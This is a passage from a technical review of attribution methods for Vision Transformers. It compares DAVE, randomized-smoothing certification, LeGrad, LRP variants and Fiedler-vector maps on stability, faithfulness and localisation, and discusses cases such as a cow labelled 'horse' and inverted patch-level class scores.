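Newer attribution methods are designed to produce stable maps. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) write each layer of a Vision Transformer as F(X) = M(X)X + B, where the matrix M(X) depends on the input. In an attention layer, for instance, M contains the attention weights. The layer's gradient has two parts, M itself and a term for how M changes with the input. DAVE drops the second term because that term can amplify tiny changes. For each of 50 copies of the image, it then applies a slight rotation, adds noise, computes the remaining part for the whole network and rotates the result back. The map is the average of these results multiplied by the pixel values.

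In one example, the researchers rotate an image by 5 degrees and shift it 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. DAVE highlights the same features before and after, while two other methods, AttnLRP and LeGrad, do not. This would be a hard test for a patch graph, because an 8-pixel shift is half a 16-pixel patch and changes the content of every patch.

Even for DAVE, the main evidence that the map is stable under small shifts is visual. Its main quantitative tests measure localisation and the effect of deleting pixels. In a test of whether the map picks out the right image from a grid of several, DAVE scored 65.76% on DeiT III, a later version of DeiT, and the next-best method scored 53.84%. On a standard Vision Transformer, DAVE led by only 1.8 points. Wróbel and colleagues also describe a flat deletion curve as stability, but that curve shows how the prediction responds as they remove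 pixels, not how the map responds to a changed image.

The same averaging could work for Fiedler vectors, but vectors with opposite signs would cancel, as in DSMI's sum over blocks. Averaging the matrices vvᵀ, where v is a unit-length Fiedler vector, avoids this. Multiplying class-specific scores by the average matrix would extend the projection described earlier to many altered copies of the image.

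### Certified maps

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) provides guarantees for individual pixels. Its procedure works with any attribution method, so it could also be applied to Fiedler maps.

1. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
2. Compute a map for each copy and mark the top K% of its pixels as important.
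3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark with probability above τ = 0.75. Otherwise, give no guarantee for it.

The certified marks then hold, with high confidence, for every change to the image whose total length is below σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is about 0.10. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee applies to the smoothed map, not the original.

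The certificate also covers only very small changes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, changing each by 8/255, as in the attacks of Hu and colleagues, produces a total change of Euclidean length about 12, roughly 120 times the certified limit.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. None of the methods used attention maps or graph eigenvectors. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, gave one of the best combinations of certified pixels and localisation. Two gradient methods applied to the last layer of a convolutional network had very high certification rates but localised no better than chance. They produced almost the same grid pattern for every image.

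For a Fiedler map, certification would depend critically on the rule that selects the object's side. If noise made the rule select the background in more than a quarter of the copies, the procedure could not certify the object's patches as important, even if the outline were identical in every copy.

### What smoothing removes

A map may be stable because it leaves out part of what the model does. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that many methods in effect explain a smoother substitute f̃ instead of the network f. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of f and f̃, summed over the data. Since f̃ is usually only implicit, they estimate the gap from how much a method changes the map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for fine, grainy maps than for smooth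 ones.

On a standard Vision Transformer, plain gradients had an average frequency of 0.222 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had 0.221. Grad-CAM had 0.181, the largest gap from plain gradients of the methods tested on this model. This gap is a crude estimate of faithfulness, because two maps can have the same average frequency but highlight different places. It also takes the plain gradient as the standard of faithfulness, so the gradient's own gap is zero by definition.

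The paper's spectral approach uses Fourier frequencies on the pixel grid rather than eigenvectors of a patch graph. The trade-off still applies to graphs, because projecting scores onto the first few Laplacian eigenvectors removes differences between strongly linked patches, whether those differences are noise or evidence.

In the five-patch graph, projecting onto the constant vector and the Fiedler vector keeps two of five dimensions. If the errors in the five scores are independent and equally large, this removes 60% of their expected squared size. But in the earlier example, where nearly all the evidence is in one object patch, the projection also removes 39% of the squared size of the true scores. If the evidence is evenly spread over the object, it removes none. The projection therefore makes the map more stable without losing part of the true scores only when the model uses the patches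 in each group equally.

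## Whether the maps show what the model used

A map can be stable and trace an object exactly but still not show what the classifier relied on, which may have been the background or one small part of the object. Localisation scores can't detect this error.

### A cow labelled "horse"

One photograph in *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) shows a cow and a man holding a rein. A linear classifier on top of a Vision Transformer labels the photograph "horse". Men with reins usually appear with horses, so the classifier probably learned to treat them as evidence of a horse.

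A Fiedler vector computed from the patch keys would probably outline the cow, or the cow and the man together. Either outline would look reasonable without explaining the label "horse". The CLS attention might cover the cow, the man or both, but it doesn't depend on the label either. Of the three methods, only a masking test measures how the score for "horse" changes when part of the image is covered. If the score collapses when the man and the rein are covered, the classifier was relying on them. If it stays high when the cow is covered, the classifier was hardly using the cow. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the causal effect of changing a feature from what most attribution methods compute, which is an association relative to some reference input.

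The same paper has a larger example using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds, most of them on a matching background in the training data. A classifier that relies on the background fails on the mismatched pictures, so researchers report its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst. With a small DINOv2 model, an ordinary linear classifier reached 72.7% on this measure. Retraining only the last layer, on data with every combination equally represented, raised it to 90.4%. The two classifiers clearly differ in how much they rely on the background, but they share every layer below the last, so their Fiedler vectors and attention maps are identical, as with the swapped "dog" and "cat" rows.

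### Better attention maps from smaller models

Rammohan and colleagues' main finding is that, in all five self-supervised families they tested, the smallest models put the largest share of the last layer's CLS attention inside the marked boxes. On Waterbirds, the share was 76.7% for a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters and 57.7% for one with 6.7 billion. The pattern did not hold for OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions. A small DeiT trained with labels localised poorly.

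On Waterbirds, backgrounds mislead the small DINOv2 model more than the largest one, although the small model's attention is more concentrated on the bird. The ordinary linear classifier scored 72.7% with the small model and 92.8% with the largest. Good localisation therefore does not mean that a classifier relies on the object. The largest model's richer patch vectors seem to matter more than how concentrated its attention is.

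The method *A²* combines the two strengths. It takes two small crops where the small model's attention is highest, passes them to the large model and trains a linear classifier on the outputs. The table compares ways of choosing the crops, again by accuracy on the worst group. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which the background is linked to the breed.

| Crops chosen by | Spawrious | Waterbirds |
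|---|---|---|
| No crops, full image | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Random position | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| Centre of the image | 43.5 | 86.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.2 | 62.9 |
| Attention of the largest DINOv2 | 73.8 | 89.9 |
| Attention of the smallest DINOv2 | 79.9 | 94.4 |

Grad-CAM is the only class-specific map here, and it scores poorly. Rammohan and colleagues argue that selectors fitted to the task tend to pick up its distractors. But if a classifier relies on water, a faithful map should highlight water, and cropping there would remove the bird. So Grad-CAM might score poorly because it is faithful. The experiment can't tell whether that is the reason, because it measures how useful a crop is, not how well the map describes the original classifier. After cropping, the new classifier can only use what is inside the crops, so the attention map limits its evidence but doesn't show what the original classifier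 used.

No one has run this experiment with eigenvector maps, although a TokenCut box could easily replace the attention crop. The closest evidence on model size comes from LOST, which put 61.9% of its boxes in the right place on VOC 2007 with the small DINO model and 60.1% with the base one. The decline might be weaker for patch graphs, because a graph of patch keys contains neither the CLS token nor the registers. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the CLS token's attention to the registers grows from 41% to 55% over the last eight layers, while the share of its attention on the bird falls. Like *A²*, an eigenvector crop would still help only when the answer depends on the main object. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the default attention did not match the task.

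### Different weights, same output

Attention maps have faced the same objection for years. The dispute began with text classifiers and is summarised in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025). Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights can't be faithful explanations, because shuffling them often leaves the prediction unchanged.

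For example, suppose three patches have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) produce the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of (0, 0, 1). The two attention maps put weight on entirely different patches, but the rest of the network receives the same vector.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the actual weights aren't shown to be wrong just because other weights exist. In the example, a head with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) makes no use of the third patch, so removing that patch would not change its output. They also pointed out that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing only the weights doesn't produce another explanation of the same model. They distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An attention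 map can be plausible and useful without being a complete account of the decision.

The reply answers the argument based on alternative weights, but attention maps still leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) add in *LeGrad* that attention maps may not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

The objection is stronger for Fiedler vectors built from keys, because the map can change even when the attention weights don't. In the earlier picture of two dogs on grass, the first two numbers of each key could encode the kind of patch, and the last two could encode which side of the picture it is on.

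| Patch | Key in network 1 | Key in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| Right dog | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| Left grass | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0) |
| Right grass | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 2) |

Network 2 halves the first two numbers of each key and doubles the last two. If its queries are scaled the opposite way, every product of a query and a key stays the same, and so do all the attention weights and class scores, for every image. But the Fiedler vector changes. In network 1, patches of the same kind have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and patches on the same side 0.2, so the Fiedler vector separates dogs from grass. In network 2, the two similarities are swapped, so the Fiedler vector separates left from right.

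Sarpong and Commey call the property that fails here implementation invariance, which requires models that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Attention maps also fail it in general, as the example with three value vectors suggests, but this rescaling doesn't affect them or the Laplace maps of Książek and colleagues, which start from attention weights. The scale DINO learns in training suits object discovery well. This reflects how DINO stores information, but the scale has no effect on its output.

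### Class evidence in the wrong place

Reading an eigenvector as a map of evidence also assumes that a patch's vector still represents that part of the image. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested a closely related assumption. They applied the classifier head, which normally receives only the CLS vector, to every patch vector and recorded its score for the correct class. They compared the average score on the object with the average on the background across all images in the PartImageNet++ dataset. For most classifiers they used the second-to-last layer, because training never affects the last layer's output patch vectors.

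A model counts as aligned if the object has the higher average in at least two thirds of the images, and inverted if this is true in fewer than one third. Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two were in between.

| Model | Images in which the object scores higher than the background |
|---|---|
| Standard Vision Transformer, base | 98.4% |
| DeiT, base | 92.2% |
| DINOv2, large | 63.5% |
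| DINOv2, large, with registers | 41.1% |
| Standard Vision Transformer, base, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT, small | 1.4% |
| CLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | 2.0% |

Every CLIP-type model tested was inverted. The inverted classifiers were still accurate, so inversion doesn't mean that a model is broken. It also doesn't mean that the model relies on the background, because attention can move information about an elephant into patches of sky, and the classifier head was never trained on patch vectors.

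To look for causes, the researchers trained small Transformers on artificial images, each containing a random 8 × 8 square as the object, surrounded by noise. The contrast between object and background strongly influenced whether a model became aligned or inverted, but changing only the random starting point could also change the outcome for models trained on the same kind of data.

They also proved that training doesn't reliably prevent inversion. Their toy model has one attention layer whose value matrix is the identity multiplied by (N + 1)α, where N is the number of patches. With suitable weights elsewhere, the model is an optimal classifier and produces the same class scores for every α above zero and every α of −1 or less. The object's patches have the higher average score for the correct class when α is positive, but the background's patches do when α is −1 or less. The difference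 between the two averages approaches zero as α grows without limit in either direction.

Schaffer and colleagues did not test eigenvector maps, but a Fiedler vector might look normal even when the model is inverted. The graph needs only a difference between object patches and background patches, and an inverted model has one. The vector could then outline the elephant while the higher class scores lay outside it. Because the vector's sign is arbitrary, it couldn't show which side had the higher scores. Multiplying patch-level class scores by eigenvectors would not correct this, since the scores would still be in the wrong place. TokenCut fails on a small DeiT, the most strongly inverted classifier in the table, but nobody has shown that the two results are related.

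### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network, one standard Vision Transformer and six newer designs. Their results suggest that a method's success on one network does little to predict its success on another. The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the newest designs.

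Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness mainly by hiding 224 randomly chosen input values at a time and checking whether the class score fell more when the map had given those values more weight. The average correlations between weight and drop in score lay between −0.072 and 0.085 for all methods and networks, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The hidden values make up less than half a percent of an image, which may be too little to affect the classifier, and the researchers limit their conclusion to these settings. A second test, which hid values in order of importance, separated the methods somewhat better. On the standard Vision Transformer, rollout had the lowest score of all. But Grad-CAM's score varied between networks, with 0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093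 on one of the newer designs.

The benchmark includes no eigenvector map. Eigenvector maps have a practical advantage over rollout because a patch graph doesn't need a CLS token. Rollout could run on only one of the eight networks because the others have no such token. On several of the newer designs, though, the final grid is 7 × 7, so the graph would have only 49 nodes.

### Methods that start from the class score

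LeGrad uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight as the map itself. Older methods use the same gradient only to reweight attention. Since a head's output for token i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, this gradient is

∂s/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ,

where s is the class score and gᵢ is the gradient of s with respect to that output. The value vectors that raw attention leaves out are therefore part of the map. LeGrad sets negative gradients to zero, averages over the heads and over all receiving tokens i, and then averages the layers.

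Bousselham and colleagues tested it on OpenCLIP. "Relevance maps" refers to the later method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. TextSpan compares features inside the network with a written description of the class. Average precision measures localisation without a fixed cut-off between object and background.

| Map | IoU with marked objects (higher is better) | Average precision (higher is better) | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) |
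|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 70.3 | 36.5 | 32.0 |
| Attention rollout | 40.6 | 74.5 | 23.0 | 44.4 |
| Raw attention | 43.8 | 76.1 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
| Relevance maps | 47.5 | 78.3 | 18.7 | 47.9 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 81.4 | 15.1 | 50.9 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 82.5 | 15.1 | 50.2 |

When localisation is measured by average precision, it ranks the maps almost exactly as the masking tests do. IoU gives a different ranking, with TextSpan lowest despite its nearly best masking scores, mostly because IoU uses a fixed cut-off. In ordinary ImageNet pictures, the evidence for the class is mostly the object itself, so a map that finds the object will also find the evidence. This makes the central objection less damaging for typical photographs, but it also means that good masking scores on ImageNet can't show that a map would reveal when a classifier relies on something else.

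Ayyar and colleagues' method, RFEM, runs rollout separately for each head, keeps only values well above that head's average, and adds up what remains. It ignores the class, while a variant, RFEM-Class, first multiplies attention by class gradients. The researchers scored each map by the gap between masking the most relevant and the least relevant parts first, with larger gaps being better. On ImageNet, RFEM scored 8.05, close to RFEM-Class's 8.33, and beat two established class-specific methods. On SALICON, whose pictures often contain several objects, RFEM scored 0.075 and RFEM-Class scored 0.30. A map that ignores the class can therefore do well when there is one main object and much worse when there are several, as R-Cut's graph without class weights also did.

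AttnLRP, which had the best ImageNet score in that comparison (8.69), passes relevance backwards from the class score. At each attention step, it gives half to the attention weights and half to the value vectors. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that such methods ignore the relevance that belongs to a token's position. Their PA-LRP splits relevance between a token's content and its position embedding in proportion to what each added, and counts both. On the base DeiT model, accuracy after removing the least relevant pixels first rose from 52.2 to 55.0 with PA-LRP. Accuracy after removing the most relevant pixels first fell from 10.8 to 9.9, which is also an improvement, but PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in half of the most-relevant-first tests.

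They also tested single words in film reviews with the language model LLaMA 2. On a masking score where higher is better, AttnLRP reached 0.779, position alone 0.771 and the two combined 0.796. Position can therefore be real evidence for a decision. In a patch graph, position hides the object and so looks like contamination, but removing it might also remove something the model used.

Eigenvector maps have been compared with few of these methods. Between them, Niu and colleagues and the DSMI paper compared them with raw attention, rollout, Grad-CAM and methods by Chefer and colleagues, but not with LeGrad, TextSpan, AttnLRP, PA-LRP or RFEM. The papers on LeGrad, PA-LRP and RFEM include no eigenvector map. R-Cut and LeGrad each beat a method from the same group, but on different networks, so their scores can't be used to rank them against each other.

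### Reading a class-specific map by region

The best argument for eigenvector maps is that they show how a network groups its input, without any labels. They work even on a network that has never learned classes and so has no class score for a class-specific method to start from. They can also show which things a layer represents similarly, such as the animal heads that Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues found clustered together, which is useful to know even if no decision depended on it.

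The regions that the eigenvectors mark out can make a noisy class-specific map easier to read. Suppose they divide the cow picture into the cow, the man with the rein, and the field. One can add up the scores for "horse" within each region without projecting them onto the eigenvectors, which would change the score of every patch. If the totals were 0.2 for the cow, 0.7 for the man and 0.1 for the field, it would be obvious that the likely mistake was relying on the man, even if the map looked like scattered dots. Adding up the scores also partly cancels random errors. If errors in different patches are independent, the average over 25 patches has a fifth of the error of a single patch.

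The regions are also sensible units to mask. Covering the cow, the man and the field in turn checks the totals directly and takes three runs of the classifier, compared with 196 for single patches. But if the eigenvectors put the cow and the man in one region, neither the totals nor the masks can separate them. They also can't show whether the classifier used the man's rein or his hat.

The closest published support comes from R-Cut, where adding the cut to the class-weighted map improved both localisation and masking scores. LIME explains predictions by hiding groups of similar neighbouring pixels and fitting a simple linear model to the resulting scores. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, the highest point of LIME's map fell inside the object's box on 87% of images for the standard Vision Transformer, second only to Grad-CAM. Using regions from a patch graph in LIME instead would test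 whether the network's own grouping explains predictions better than grouping pixels by colour.
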